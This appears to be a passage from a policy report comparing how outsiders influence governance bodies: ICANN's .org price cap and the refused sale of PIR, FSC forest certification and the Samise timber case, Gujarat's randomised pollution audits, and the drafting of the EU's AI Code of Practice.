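Public Interest Registry, a non-profit owned by the Internet Society, runs the .org domain. Its 2013 contract with ICANN capped its price to registrars at $8.25 a name and annual increases at 10 per cent. In spring 2019 ICANN's staff proposed a new contract without the price cap, modelled on the one ICANN uses for the 1,200 or so domain endings it has added since 2012. They argued that customers now had plenty of alternatives, so competition would hold prices down.

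A charity that has used one web address for twenty years cannot easily switch, because its supporters, its email and every link to its site depend on that address. NPR, the YMCA, AARP and other American non-profits told ICANN that .org owners had reasonably expected the price cap to stay, according to CircleID's *Non-Profit Organizations Oppose the Removal of .ORG Price Cap* (2019).

ICANN's *Second quarter 2019 Archives by date* (2019) holds 3,326 messages on the proposal to remove the .org price cap. The Internet Commerce Association, which represents domain name investors, analysed the messages and reported in CircleID (2020) that 98.1 per cent opposed the change. The association had a stake in low renewal fees, and its online template generated many of the comments. *org price cap complaints more like “spam” says Ombudsman* (Murphy, 2019) reports that ICANN's ombudsman called many of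 the comments "more akin to spam". ICANN signed the contract without the cap on 30 June 2019.

The ombudsman had a point about the template, but Resnick's rule for the IETF would still have required an answer to the argument in it.

### A ruling without an order

ICANN's bylaws allow two kinds of appeal. Someone can ask the board to reconsider a decision and, if that fails, request an independent review, in which outside arbitrators decide whether ICANN broke its own articles or bylaws. The EFF requested reconsideration, mainly over a clause on suspending names in trademark disputes. Namecheap, a registrar that manages over ten million names, did the same over the price cap. The board refused Namecheap in November 2019, and the company began an independent review three months later. Namecheap is not a public member and had its own reasons for wanting low wholesale prices, but it took up the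 non-profits' objection.

In December 2022, three arbitrators found that ICANN had not acted openly, because its public explanation was two paragraphs long and left several of the main objections unanswered (International Centre for Dispute Resolution, *Final Declaration of the Independent Review Process Panel*, 2022). The staff's report on the comments mostly listed them. The arbitrators also held that dropping the cap was a policy decision that the board had to make at a formal meeting announced in advance. For the same reasons, they found that ICANN had skipped the steps its bylaws require for determining what is in the global public interest.

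The evidence on the second point came from ICANN's own files. A staff timetable had provisionally scheduled board approval for 10 June 2019. That February, a staff member told another registry that a board workshop had given the "all clear" on price caps. Nobody took minutes of the workshop, and ICANN claimed legal privilege over almost all its other internal documents. ICANN replied that the board had known about the plan and supported it, so a formal vote would have changed nothing. The arbitrators accepted that this was possible but said they were judging the process, not the result. They rejected Namecheap's discrimination claim and ruled that its complaint about a third domain ending, .biz, came too late.

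The ruling also describes an earlier attempt by the board to drop price caps on the older endings, which it abandoned after a public outcry. So public comments had worked at least once, when the board itself had to face them.

Namecheap wanted the panel to annul the decision, but the bylaws let arbitrators "declare" a breach and only "recommend" a remedy. The bylaws also describe a ruling as binding and, a few lines later, allow the board to reject it. The panel found the two statements hard to reconcile and followed the more specific one. It recommended that the board consider an open process on whether price caps served the public interest, commission an economic study, and approach the registries about some form of price control.

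Gregory Leonard, an economist hired by ICANN, concluded that .org and .info, the other ending still in dispute, lacked "substantial and durable market power", according to ICANN (2024). In four years without a cap, PIR had not raised the .org price, and the .info price had risen no faster than the old cap allowed. Namecheap answered that the registries were probably waiting for the case to end, and that Leonard had not estimated how many customers would leave if prices rose. In November 2024 the board kept the contracts as they were. BTW Media reports that the board had reviewed Leonard's work, Namecheap's response and the 2019 comments. That review seems to fall short of the open process the panel had suggested.

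Namecheap went to court in Los Angeles, and a judge confirmed the ruling in February 2025. That summer, the court refused to make ICANN open price talks because ICANN had considered the recommendations, which left nothing to enforce (Murphy, 2025, *Namecheap loses attempt to bring back .org price caps*). Namecheap had also filed for a second independent review, which it later dropped, and cctld.ru's *Namecheap drops ICANN litigation* notes that each side paid its own costs.

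By August 2025 PIR had not raised the .org price. The commercial company that runs .info had raised its price every year, from $10.84 in 2019 to $19, but six increases at the old cap of 10 per cent would have brought it to $19.20. The campaigners' fears have not come true so far. The years until the contracts expire in 2029 will be a better test of Namecheap's suspicion, now that the litigation is over. Owners have some protection because they get notice of an increase and can renew for up to ten years before it takes effect.

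A charity could probably use the arbitration procedure that Namecheap used against ICANN. The arbitrators held that losing a say in a decision counts as an injury if the claimant has a concrete interest in the outcome. ICANN also pays the arbitrators unless a claim is frivolous, and their fees came to about $856,000 in Namecheap's case. But claimants pay their own lawyers and witnesses. Namecheap used two economists and a regulatory expert in a case that lasted 34 months, and won a finding about procedure.

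### The community's own powers

ICANN's bylaws give its community as a whole much better terms than they give other claimants. If the community brings an independent review, ICANN also pays for the community's lawyers and experts, and the board must comply within 30 days if the community wins.

The community gained this right in 2016, when the US government gave up its oversight of ICANN's core functions and ICANN rewrote its bylaws to replace that oversight. Five groups hold the new powers jointly through an association called the Empowered Community: the council's parent organisation for domain name policy, the managers of country endings such as .uk, the regional bodies that hand out internet addresses, the governments' committee and the users' committee. Each has one vote, and an action fails if more than one group objects.

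| Power | Groups that must support it |
|---|---|
| Reject a budget or strategic plan | Four |
| Reject a change to an ordinary bylaw | Three |
| Approve a change to a fundamental bylaw | Three |
| Start a community independent review | Three |
| Remove a director chosen by the nominating committee | Three |
| Remove the whole board | Four |

Public members have one vote of their own, through the users' committee. Non-commercial users share a second vote with registries, registrars and business groups, which would rarely agree with them about prices. A campaign against the .org contract would therefore have needed support from at least two of the three remaining groups, none of which had much to do with .org.

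The groups have approved several changes to fundamental bylaws since 2017, but they do not appear to have rejected a budget or removed a director. The powers may still restrain directors, who know about them, though nobody can measure that effect. They are badly suited to ordinary disputes, because the community cannot reject a contract renewal, and few people would block the whole organisation's budget over the price of one domain ending.

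### The sale that ICANN refused

On 13 November 2019, less than five months after the price cap on .org domains ended, the Internet Society agreed to sell PIR, the .org registry, to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for about $1.1 billion. Under the deal, PIR would become a for-profit company and borrow $360 million, nearly four times its yearly revenue.

The Internet Society had a respectable case for selling PIR. PIR had given it over $48 million in 2018, nearly all of which depended on sales of one domain ending, .org. A $1 billion endowment would replace that money if it earned 4.8 per cent a year, and the society pays for public goods, including support for the IETF. But charities, who had hardly been consulted beforehand, would be dealing with an owner that had a profit motive and no price cap. They also feared that it might suspend the names of groups that governments or companies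 disliked, or exploit registrants' data.

PIR's contract required ICANN's consent to a change of control, and ICANN could not withhold it unreasonably. ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020) records that ICANN asked PIR for more information on 9 December, 19 February and 3 April, and that the two sides extended the deadline five times. PIR supplied hundreds of pages but would not give the investors' exact shares. ICANN received more than 30 letters, protesters handed in a petition outside its Los Angeles office, and the board held a public forum in March.

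Ethos and PIR responded by offering to write new commitments into the contract. They would limit price increases until June 2027, restoring a limit that ICANN had just removed, and set up a Stewardship Council that could veto changes to the policies on censorship and personal data. The board objected to the council because PIR's own directors would approve its members, so the owners might capture it, and because ICANN would have to enforce promises that PIR's non-profit status had until then made unnecessary.

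ICANN is a Californian non-profit corporation, so the state's attorney general supervises whether it keeps to its purposes. Attorney General Xavier Becerra subpoenaed ICANN in January 2020. On 15 April he urged it to reject the sale of the .org registry to Ethos, citing the debt, the secrecy about Ethos's plans and investors, and the special character of .org. He added that he would take "whatever action necessary" to protect non-profits. On 30 April ICANN's board refused consent.

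### How much the letter decided

The timing suggests that the letter mattered a good deal. It came five days before ICANN's 20 April deadline. The parties agreed to a last extension the next day, and two weeks later the board refused for reasons that largely matched Becerra's.

The board denied that the letter settled the matter, calling it one factor that did "not alone determine or require this outcome". Some evidence also supports the board's account. ICANN had been asking about the structure and financing of the sale since December, it had itself judged the Stewardship Council inadequate, and authorities in Pennsylvania, where PIR is incorporated, had not yet approved the conversion. But the board also had a reason to play down the letter, because ICANN presents itself as a global institution and would not want to admit that an official of one American state had made its decision.

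The letter's main effect was probably on legal risk. Without it, PIR could have sued over a refusal, arguing that ICANN had withheld consent unreasonably, while approval would have risked little worse than bad publicity. After the letter, the state that supervises ICANN could have sued over an approval, and an official's reasoning supported a refusal. The board might have refused even without the letter.

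Public members helped produce the letter. Becerra relied partly on opposition from other organisations and politicians, and noted that almost nobody except the parties and their advisers supported the sale. About 3,300 comments on the price cap had not changed the outcome in 2019, when ICANN's staff wanted the new contract and could simply sign it. In 2020 the sale needed ICANN's agreement, so delay and doubt helped the objectors.

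After the decision, the Internet Society complained that ICANN had acted as a regulator, which it was never meant to be. The campaigners gave this complaint too little weight. ICANN's job is to keep the domain name system running stably, and nobody had shown that .org would stop working. PIR expected its managers to stay and projected that it could repay the loan. The board dismissed the projections as speculative, but all projections are, and the same objection could justify refusing almost any purchase that involves debt. The board did say it was not judging private equity owners in general. In ICANN (2020), it said the entire board stood by the decision, although one director had taken no part in the vote.

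Becerra's role also raises a question of fairness. Charities in Nairobi or Jakarta also use .org and benefited from his letter, but their own governments have no comparable power over ICANN. If he had favoured the sale, those charities could have done nothing about it.

### European law and the public directory of owners

Privacy advocates inside ICANN had waited much longer for outside help. ICANN's contracts required registrars to publish every domain name holder's name, postal address, telephone number and email address in a directory called WHOIS. The non-commercial users' group objected that this exposed dissidents, bloggers and people hiding from stalkers. Trademark owners and the police used the directory to find people and wanted to keep it open. European data protection authorities raised concerns in 2003, but ICANN's working groups could not agree on any large change.

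The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applied from 25 May 2018, with fines of up to 20 million euros or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Registrars with European customers had to choose between breaking the law and breaking their contracts with ICANN. On 17 May ICANN's board adopted emergency rules requiring registrars to hide most personal details from the public, and to give reasonable access to people with a legitimate need for them. ICANN still wanted registrars to collect the same information. It sued EPAG, a German registrar that planned to stop collecting details of extra contacts, but courts in Bonn and Cologne refused to order EPAG to keep collecting them.

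The advocates can claim little credit for the law, which EU legislators wrote with much larger collectors of data in mind. But it brought registrars over to their side. Registrars had lived with the open directory for years, and now they needed ICANN to close it. When ICANN set up a group to write permanent rules, the group's non-commercial members had the law behind them, and trademark owners had to argue for exceptions. The permanent policy took effect in August 2025.

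People still dispute who may see the hidden details and how quickly, and security researchers complain that it has become harder to trace the owners of fraudulent sites. The EU itself partly sided with the researchers in a 2022 cybersecurity law, which requires registries and registrars to keep accurate records and answer legitimate requests for them.

### Greenpeace leaves the FSC

Greenpeace International, which helped to found the FSC, let its membership lapse in March 2018, complaining about how the whole system worked in practice. The EFF had left the W3C six months earlier over a single decision.

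Greenpeace International's *Statement on Forest Certification and Guidance for Companies and Consumers* (2018) called the FSC's principles and three-chamber governance admirable, but said that certifiers applied the rules unevenly and that certification fell short particularly where public institutions were weak and corruption was high. It also said the FSC focused on commercial logging and did too little to protect forests on a large scale. Its most specific demand was that the FSC publish digital maps of certified forests and of the areas it rated as low risk, so that outsiders could check them.

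The FSC answered point by point in a reply that Renewable Carbon reprinted as *FSC responses to Greenpeace International statement* (2018). It said that the same criteria applied in every country, with more frequent audits where the risk was higher, and cited a study of a certified forest in Malaysia that had found more mammal species there than anywhere else the researchers looked. It agreed that it was a tool for forestry, since that was its mandate. Its answer on maps was weaker. It promised new digital tools and pointed to a 2014 motion on more open reporting of audits, which members had passed unanimously, but four years later that work was still only "under way".

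Greenpeace said in its own statement that it left because of the failures. FSC US's *Statement about Greenpeace International* (2018) instead attributed the departure to Greenpeace's earlier decision to hand power to its national offices. That decision does explain why the offices in Canada, China, New Zealand and the United States could remain members.

Little seems to have changed after the exit. FSC (2018) said on the day that it would not alter how the chambers worked, and under the voting formula it did not. *Pressure on FSC to address transparency and conflict of interest concerns* (2020) reports that critics were still complaining about unpublished maps in August 2020. Earthsight's open letter, *FSC is no longer fit for purpose and must urgently reform*, says that Fern, another forest campaign group, also left.

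Greenpeace weakened its own walkout by still telling buyers that the FSC's strictest label, for products made entirely from certified wood, was the best choice when they could not use recycled material. It warned them only about the "Mix" label, which allows some uncertified wood. It had good reason for this, since it thought the main rival scheme, PEFC, served the timber industry, and a boycott of the FSC would have sent buyers there. But its advice left demand for the FSC label mostly intact, and the FSC could reply that it remained Greenpeace International's only choice for forest certification.

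The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, though they would have complained most effectively if they had stayed. A believable threat to leave can strengthen a complaint, but only until the person leaves. The FSC's 2022 motion on cleared land passed so easily that one more vote against it would have made no difference, though an organisation with Greenpeace's staff and reputation might have persuaded others. The Greenpeace offices that were still members could vote, but none of them was in the Congo Basin, the Amazon or Indonesia.

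## Checking that companies comply

Greenpeace International left the FSC, complaining that certifiers applied good rules unevenly. Public members who win a vote on a rule still need a certifier to check in the forest whether a company follows it, and at the FSC the company hires and pays the certifier.

### Who checks whom

The FSC writes the rules but does not issue certificates. According to FSC's *Certification system*, a forest company chooses a certifier, which sends an auditor. An expert who took no part in the audit reviews the report, and the certifier decides whether to grant the certificate. Audits continue for as long as the company holds the certificate. The FSC has no say in what certifiers charge. Bureau Veritas, a large certifier, states in *FSC® certification documents and standards* that its funding comes from its clients' payments.

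Assurance Services International (ASI) accredits the certifiers and checks each of them every year, in its offices, remotely and in the field. Certifiers pay for accreditation, so ASI also earns money from those it checks. But the FSC uses only one accreditor, so a certifier that dislikes ASI's findings cannot switch to another, while a forest company can look for another certifier. ASI can suspend a certifier but cannot suspend a forest company or order it to correct a problem. It has to take the problem to the certifier, which may disagree.

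Outsiders can complain, but the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) asks them to start as close to the problem as possible, usually with the company or its certifier. At KPMG, one such certifier, the *Dispute Resolution Procedures* (2022) give the person handling a dispute 28 days to write a report. That person sees the records behind the original decision and can question staff and the complainant. Those records will not include anything the auditor missed in the forest.

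| Link | What can get lost | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Company to auditor | Government sanctions, and logs brought in from elsewhere | Inspectors, neighbours, workers |
| Auditor to certifier | Anything the auditor saw but did not write down | Someone who repeats the visit |
| Certifier to ASI | Problems at sites that ASI does not visit | Complainants who know the site |
| Seller to buyer | Uncertified wood sold as certified | Someone who compares both sides' records |

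Assurance Services International (ASI) can check only a small part of certifiers' work. One American certifier, SCS, manages about 200 forest certificates and about 4,000 for companies that process or trade certified wood, according to ASI's *FSC SCS Assessment Detail*. Complaints help ASI decide where to look. It sent a team to Australia in June 2025 because an earlier complaint investigation had recommended a special check on SCS.

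The FSC itself decides whether to keep dealing with a company, and this can take years. In The Borneo Project's *FSC Latest*, campaigners describe a complaint that a group of NGOs filed in 2022 against Samling, a Malaysian logging company. Almost three years later the FSC confirmed, mainly from satellite evidence, that Samling had logged illegally inside a national park. A finding doesn't always bring the expected penalty either. Eco-Business' *FSC puts timber processor on probation after ‘scathing’ investigation* reports that an FSC panel recommended cutting ties with the Austrian company Holzindustrie Schweighofer. The FSC first put the company on probation, then cut ties a few months later, in 2017.

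### A certified forest in the Amazon

Samise, one of Brazil's biggest logging companies, held an FSC certificate for a decade. It logs 59,408 hectares of a national forest in the state of Pará under a government concession. Earthsight's *Watch your step! The Dutch decking built with suspect Amazon timber* gives the fullest account of its case, using court files, official documents and satellite images.

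Inspectors from ICMBio, the agency that manages Brazil's federal protected areas, found the first evidence in spring 2023. Logs on a neighbouring farm had Samise's identification tags but lacked the required transport permits. At the company's river port, the inspectors found tags that someone had scratched and replaced. The suspect wood came to only 62.5 cubic metres, but on 25 May ICMBio banned all of Samise's operations. Eleven days later, Samise moved 3,800 cubic metres of a red hardwood, angelim vermelho, to a sawmill.

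Samise went to court, and a judge lifted the ban in early July. The judge accepted that the owners had shown good faith by paying for DNA tests to compare the logs on the farm with Samise's logs and stumps. The laboratory concluded that they did not match. Earthsight found that the laboratory belonged to a company whose co-owner also owned Samise.

A week after the ruling, inspectors caught employees sanding the original numbers off logs and putting on new ones. The inspectors suspected tampering with more than 600 logs. This time the Brazilian Forest Service, which runs the concession, suspended the contract. The certifier, Imaflora, then suspended the FSC certificate.

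| Date | Brazilian authorities | Imaflora |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2023 | ICMBio bans all operations | Takes no action |
| 31 July 2023 | Forest Service suspends the concession | Suspends the certificate on 7 August, until October |
| February 2024 | | Suspends it over labour problems |
| March 2025 | Forest Service suspends the concession over unpaid fees | Suspends it from April to October |
| September 2025 | A court convicts Samise in one of two criminal cases | |
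| December 2025 | | Suspends it over maps of conservation areas |
| 24 March 2026 | | Ends the certificate |

Imaflora first suspended Samise's certificate 74 days after ICMBio's ban and ended it 34 months after the ban. Imaflora's *Company Response* (2026) says that Samise never told the certifier about the ban and that Imaflora learned of the trouble only in August 2023. It then acted within the week, so most of the first delay came from not knowing. The later delay is harder to excuse, because by the end of 2025 Imaflora had suspended Samise four times and a court had convicted the company. Imaflora ended the certificate on the day Earthsight sent it the findings and called the timing a coincidence, which is possible because the certificate had been suspended since December.

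Samise denies any illegality. It told Earthsight that thieves and vandals could explain the tags on the farm, and that weather had worn the numbers off logs stored outdoors. The second criminal case was still open when Earthsight published.

Some of the evidence about sales is also weaker than the evidence from the port. The sawmill exported over 1,000 cubic metres of Samise's wood to Dutch importers while the certificate was suspended in 2023, and 831 more during the 2025 suspension. Shipping records marked some of this wood as FSC. But the sawmill might have bought some of it while Samise could still sell it as certified, so the marking alone does not prove a false claim.

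### The FSC's account and its reforms

The FSC requires certified companies to obey the law, so a government ban is directly relevant to certification. But FSC's *Company Response* (2026) explains that no specific rule requires a company to report such a ban to its certifier. Auditors are supposed to discover it. A company that loses its certificate must tell its certified customers in writing within three days. If the same rule applied to telling certifiers about government sanctions, Samise would only have had to send a letter, though a company that hides logs might hide the sanction too. Earthsight wants certifiers to search for sanctions themselves. Imaflora now instructs its audit teams to check for ICMBio infractions and federal lawsuits.

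On 30 June 2026, FSC (2026) said it had referred a recent report on its system to ASI for investigation. It did not name the report, but the concerns it listed, about what companies must disclose and how carefully certifiers audit, match Earthsight's. It also defended its layers of oversight and conceded that all certification systems have limitations.

Its main reform is to compare the records of buyers and sellers. ASI picks a product and collects a year or more of sales and purchase records from every certified company that trades in it. Companies must report even if they sold nothing, according to PAP News' *New investigation into certified takeaway food container supply chains*. If a mill reports selling 100 cubic metres of certified plywood but its customers report buying 260 from it, ASI can tell without inspecting the wood that 160 cubic metres need explaining.

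One such investigation, into birch plywood, began in 2023, partly out of concern that Russian timber was reaching buyers through other countries. It led the FSC to block eight companies. One of the four blocked in May 2026 had sold plywood that broke the rules while telling its certifier, from 2020 to July 2024, that it had sold no FSC material (FSC, 2026). A certifier who saw only that company's books could have continued to believe this.

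These investigations are slow and cover one product at a time. FSC's *Final results of the Vietnam Forest Management investigation* (2025) appeared in August and used figures from 2022. FSC's *Preliminary findings of the Pterocarpus investigation* (2026), on an African hardwood, came 16 months after the investigation began and drew on data from 807 companies in 53 countries. In the plywood case, some companies did not cooperate and others had left the scheme before ASI could trace the wood through them, according to FSC's *Final results of the birch plywood supply chain investigation*.

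The digital system that members backed in Panama would make the comparison routine. According to Robinson, sellers would report the volume and species of every sale with an FSC claim, and buyers would confirm each report. But comparing sales would not have exposed what inspectors suspected at Samise's port, because the records can all agree if a company renumbers an illegal log before first selling it.

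Laboratory tests can help there. Scientists can identify a species from its cells or DNA, and sometimes estimate where a tree grew from the chemistry of the wood. The FSC helped found World Forest ID, which collects reference samples from known places for this purpose. Matching a log to its stump, as Samise's laboratory tried to do, is a stricter test, but its reliability depends on the people who choose the samples and run it. Outsiders can also test finished products. Earthsight cites a March 2024 test by the British consumer group Which? that found wood in some bamboo toilet paper.

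None of these reforms changes who pays the certifier. FSC members passed a motion in 2017 to examine threats to the system's integrity, after discussions about companies paying certifiers directly. FSC's *Can CBs deliver independent audits* (2017) includes a response favoring milder steps, such as guidelines on how many days an audit should take. According to Earthsight's *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting*, a later report for the FSC acknowledged the risk and recommended more research. The FSC worried that a new payment model would raise costs and attract few companies, and left the question open in 2021.

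### Changing who hires the auditor

The best causal evidence on that question comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They randomly assigned 233 of the 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors.

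The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000.
- Engineers from independent colleges revisited a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
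- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also had engineers recheck some of the plants under the old system, without telling the regulator the results. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of those plants met the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, but the engineers found that only 41 per cent did. Most of the auditors' figures fell just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as compliant.

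Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant, and did so for about 5 per cent of readings. Some firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants they had not chosen, so the improvement did not come just from better auditors signing up for the new system. Higher pay does not explain it either, since the same firms went on under-reporting elsewhere.

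Plants also polluted less under the new system. Six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as a 28 per cent fall. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though the researchers had reason to think those readings were real. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, probably because the regulator took severe action mostly against plants far above the limit. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of cases, compared with under 10 per cent for plants just over it.

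Duflo and colleagues could not say how much of the effect came from changing who paid, because every plant in the new system got all the changes at once. They doubt that any one change would work alone. A plant that chooses its auditor can still shop for a lenient one even if a fund pays, and a better-paid auditor whom nobody checks can take the extra money without reporting more accurately. Reported pollution jumped when bonuses for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own, but the researchers did not randomise their timing. The trial lasted only two years, and the engineers might in time have begun to collude with the auditors. The results convinced Gujarat to assign auditors at random across the state from 2015, using software so that neither plants nor officials could choose them.

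Gujarat's plants had to accept an audit, but a forest company can give up its FSC certificate if the auditor becomes too strict. This is a real obstacle to assigning auditors at random, and some loggers in the Congo Basin have already left certification. The case for random assignment is strongest where buyers or governments insist on the label. The FSC could also copy Gujarat's unannounced rechecks without changing the fees, since ASI already makes some unannounced visits.

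### What public members can do

Gujarat needed engineers to measure soot, but not to choose which plants to revisit. It drew the plants by lot, so companies could not predict a visit. A public member could add a few sites where people nearby have reported trouble. For example, residents of the community of about 32 families closest to Samise's operations told Earthsight that soil from the logging roads was filling their streams and that neither the company nor the government had consulted them. The first suspicious logs turned up on a farm outside the concession, where an auditor checking the concession might never have gone.

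Public members also need the full reports. The FSC publishes its forest audits, and Earthsight used one from December 2025 to show how much Samise planned to cut that year. To trace the wood after that, Earthsight had to use state transport records, because the FSC promises public audit reports for forests but not for the companies that trade the wood. Anyone can compare dates or volumes in these files, but judging whether a harvest plan overstates the number of trees takes a forester, so a public member would do better to ask one than to try to learn the whole subject.

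A right to trigger unannounced checks would be more useful than the present right to complain, which usually requires outsiders to go to the company or certifier first. ASI visited Australia after a complaint, but only once an investigation had recommended it. Public members could instead trigger a fixed number of checks each year, with ASI or another body sending the inspectors. The fixed number would limit the cost and discourage campaigners from using every check on the same company. Inspectors may need the company's roads or boats to reach a remote forest, so checks can't always be a complete surprise.

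Finally, public members can publish refusals, such as when a company will not hand over its sales records or a certifier rejects its own auditor's advice. Earthsight at first believed that Imaflora had ignored its auditors' January 2024 recommendation to suspend Samise's certificate. Imaflora replied that it had followed the advice and suspended the certificate on 1 February. A public list of each recommendation, the decision and its date would have settled this without an exchange of letters. It would also expose careless certifiers, while protecting careful ones from mistaken criticism.

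## Who judges frontier AI safety claims today

A forest company that wants the FSC label has to admit an auditor, and an accreditor checks the auditor's firm. Frontier AI has no equivalent system of checks. Developers test their own models and report the results, and outsiders can usually examine those claims only with the developer's permission.

Few organisations outside the companies judge frontier AI safety claims. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models from several companies. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, measures what frontier models can do and reviews developers' own risk assessments. It lists past partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, works with the British institute, and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. The same small group of specialists therefore advises regulators and relies on companies for access. The EU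 has gone furthest towards making examination a legal duty, and about a thousand people took part in the process that shaped its rules.

### Drafting the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and leaves the details to a Code of Practice. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

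The AI Office, part of the European Commission, picked thirteen independent experts to lead four working groups, and drafting began in September 2024. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) reports that around 1,000 stakeholders took part. The Commission says they could comment at each meeting or in writing within two weeks.

By headcount, public members seemed to do well. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a report by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, says that the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations, of which only about 30 were on the list of model providers. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that the other participants heavily outweighed the developers.

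The developers, however, also met the chairs in separate workshops. The Commission's reason was that the Code mainly addressed them. That is a sensible reason to hear them separately, since they know which tests are practical, but it does not explain why nobody else received the minutes. Sources told the campaigners that the other participants had been promised them. Those participants attended large online meetings where they could not unmute themselves or type a comment. They submitted questions beforehand, other participants voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. At the IETF, a serious objection from one person keeps an issue open until somebody answers it. In the Code meetings, an objection with few votes might never come up, though its author could still send it in writing.

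As usual, small organisations were short of staff, and often had only one or two people to follow the whole process. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of participants to find allies. She did not get one, so she wrote down the names on her screen and looked them up afterwards. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-expression group, recalls officials telling them that only minor changes were still possible. Reporters Without Borders walked out, while others stayed, fearing the text would get weaker without them. The developers seem to have kept their access to the end. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access in the last weeks of drafting.

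The campaigners published before the Code was finished and relied partly on anonymous insiders. The Commission denied that companies had more access than others. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the campaigners that the arrangement could count as a compromise, because the AI Act did not require the Commission to include civil society.

### The consultants and the Ombudsman

The AI Office also hired the French firm Wavestone, the Italian firm Intellera and the Brussels think tank CEPS as consultants to help run the process. Insiders told the campaigners that the consultants collected questions for meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Wavestone helps French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells AI services, and CEPS has Microsoft, Google and Meta among its paying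 members. If a summary leaves out an argument, whoever submitted it may never find out. There is no evidence that the consultants left anything out, and Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest.

Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* reports that in May 2025 the two groups complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. They argued that the Commission's own tender had ruled out bidders with conflicting interests. The Ombudsman does not appear to have published a decision on this complaint. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* names three open inquiries into AI, none about the consultants.

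Corporate Europe Observatory got further with a separate complaint, made in July 2025, about the technical standards that European standards bodies are writing under the AI Act. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case sixteen months later, on 25 November 2026, without finding maladministration, according to the case page that carries the reply from the European Commission (2026). She did ask the Commission to secure more openness from the standards bodies, but her requests are not binding (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

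### Fundamental rights, from draft to final text

Risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination, are the best-documented example of a public concern whose status changed during the drafting. The second draft, of December 2024, required developers to look for systemic risks, such as help with nuclear weapons or a loss of human control. They only had to consider "additional" risks, which included most risks to rights, democracy and the environment. "Large-scale, illegal discrimination" was still among the risks they had to look for.

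Google and Microsoft each sent EU governments a confidential paper asking for checks on discrimination risk to become optional. The campaigners obtained both papers and found that the request was worded identically. In the third draft, of March 2025, the chairs moved discrimination to the optional group of risks. Developers would have to check for it only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. Van der Geest objected that the developers would decide what was foreseeable. Civil society organisations protested in an open letter, and eight current and former members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission expressing "great concern".

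The final text partly reversed this change. According to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, its fixed list of systemic risks still excludes fundamental rights, but developers must also list any other risks from their model that could be systemic. Brando Benifei, the Italian MEP who helped steer the AI Act through the Parliament, said that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights. He told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that developers had also "obtained important concessions" and so had no excuse for breaking the Code.

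The identical wording shows that the two companies coordinated, and the chairs then did what they had asked. But the drafters also gave their own reason. A general-purpose model has many uses that its developer never learns about, so they thought that companies building products on the model should answer for rights violations in those products. This argument is reasonable, but less convincing when a bias comes from the model's own training data. It is harder to tell who caused the partial reversal. The text changed after members of the Parliament took up a point that civil society groups had raised for months without success. The public members may have influenced the text mainly through those politicians, much as Codex observers need a government to adopt their proposals.

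### The Code in 2026

The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025, according to DLA Piper's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The European Parliament's research service counts 40 measures in it, covering transparency, copyright, and safety and security (EPRS, 2025). The duties it covers took effect that August, and under the Act's timetable the Commission could fine developers from August 2026. Most of the largest developers signed. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter.

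Under that chapter, developers of the most capable models send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model. They must also have independent evaluators test the model, unless it is about as safe as one already assessed or they have searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The public receives only a summary, and only where publishing one would help people assess or reduce the risk. Public members therefore have to trust the AI Office's reading of the full documents, as consumer groups at Codex have to trust JECFA's. The Act's advisory forum includes civil society, industry and academics, but it has no vote on any particular model.

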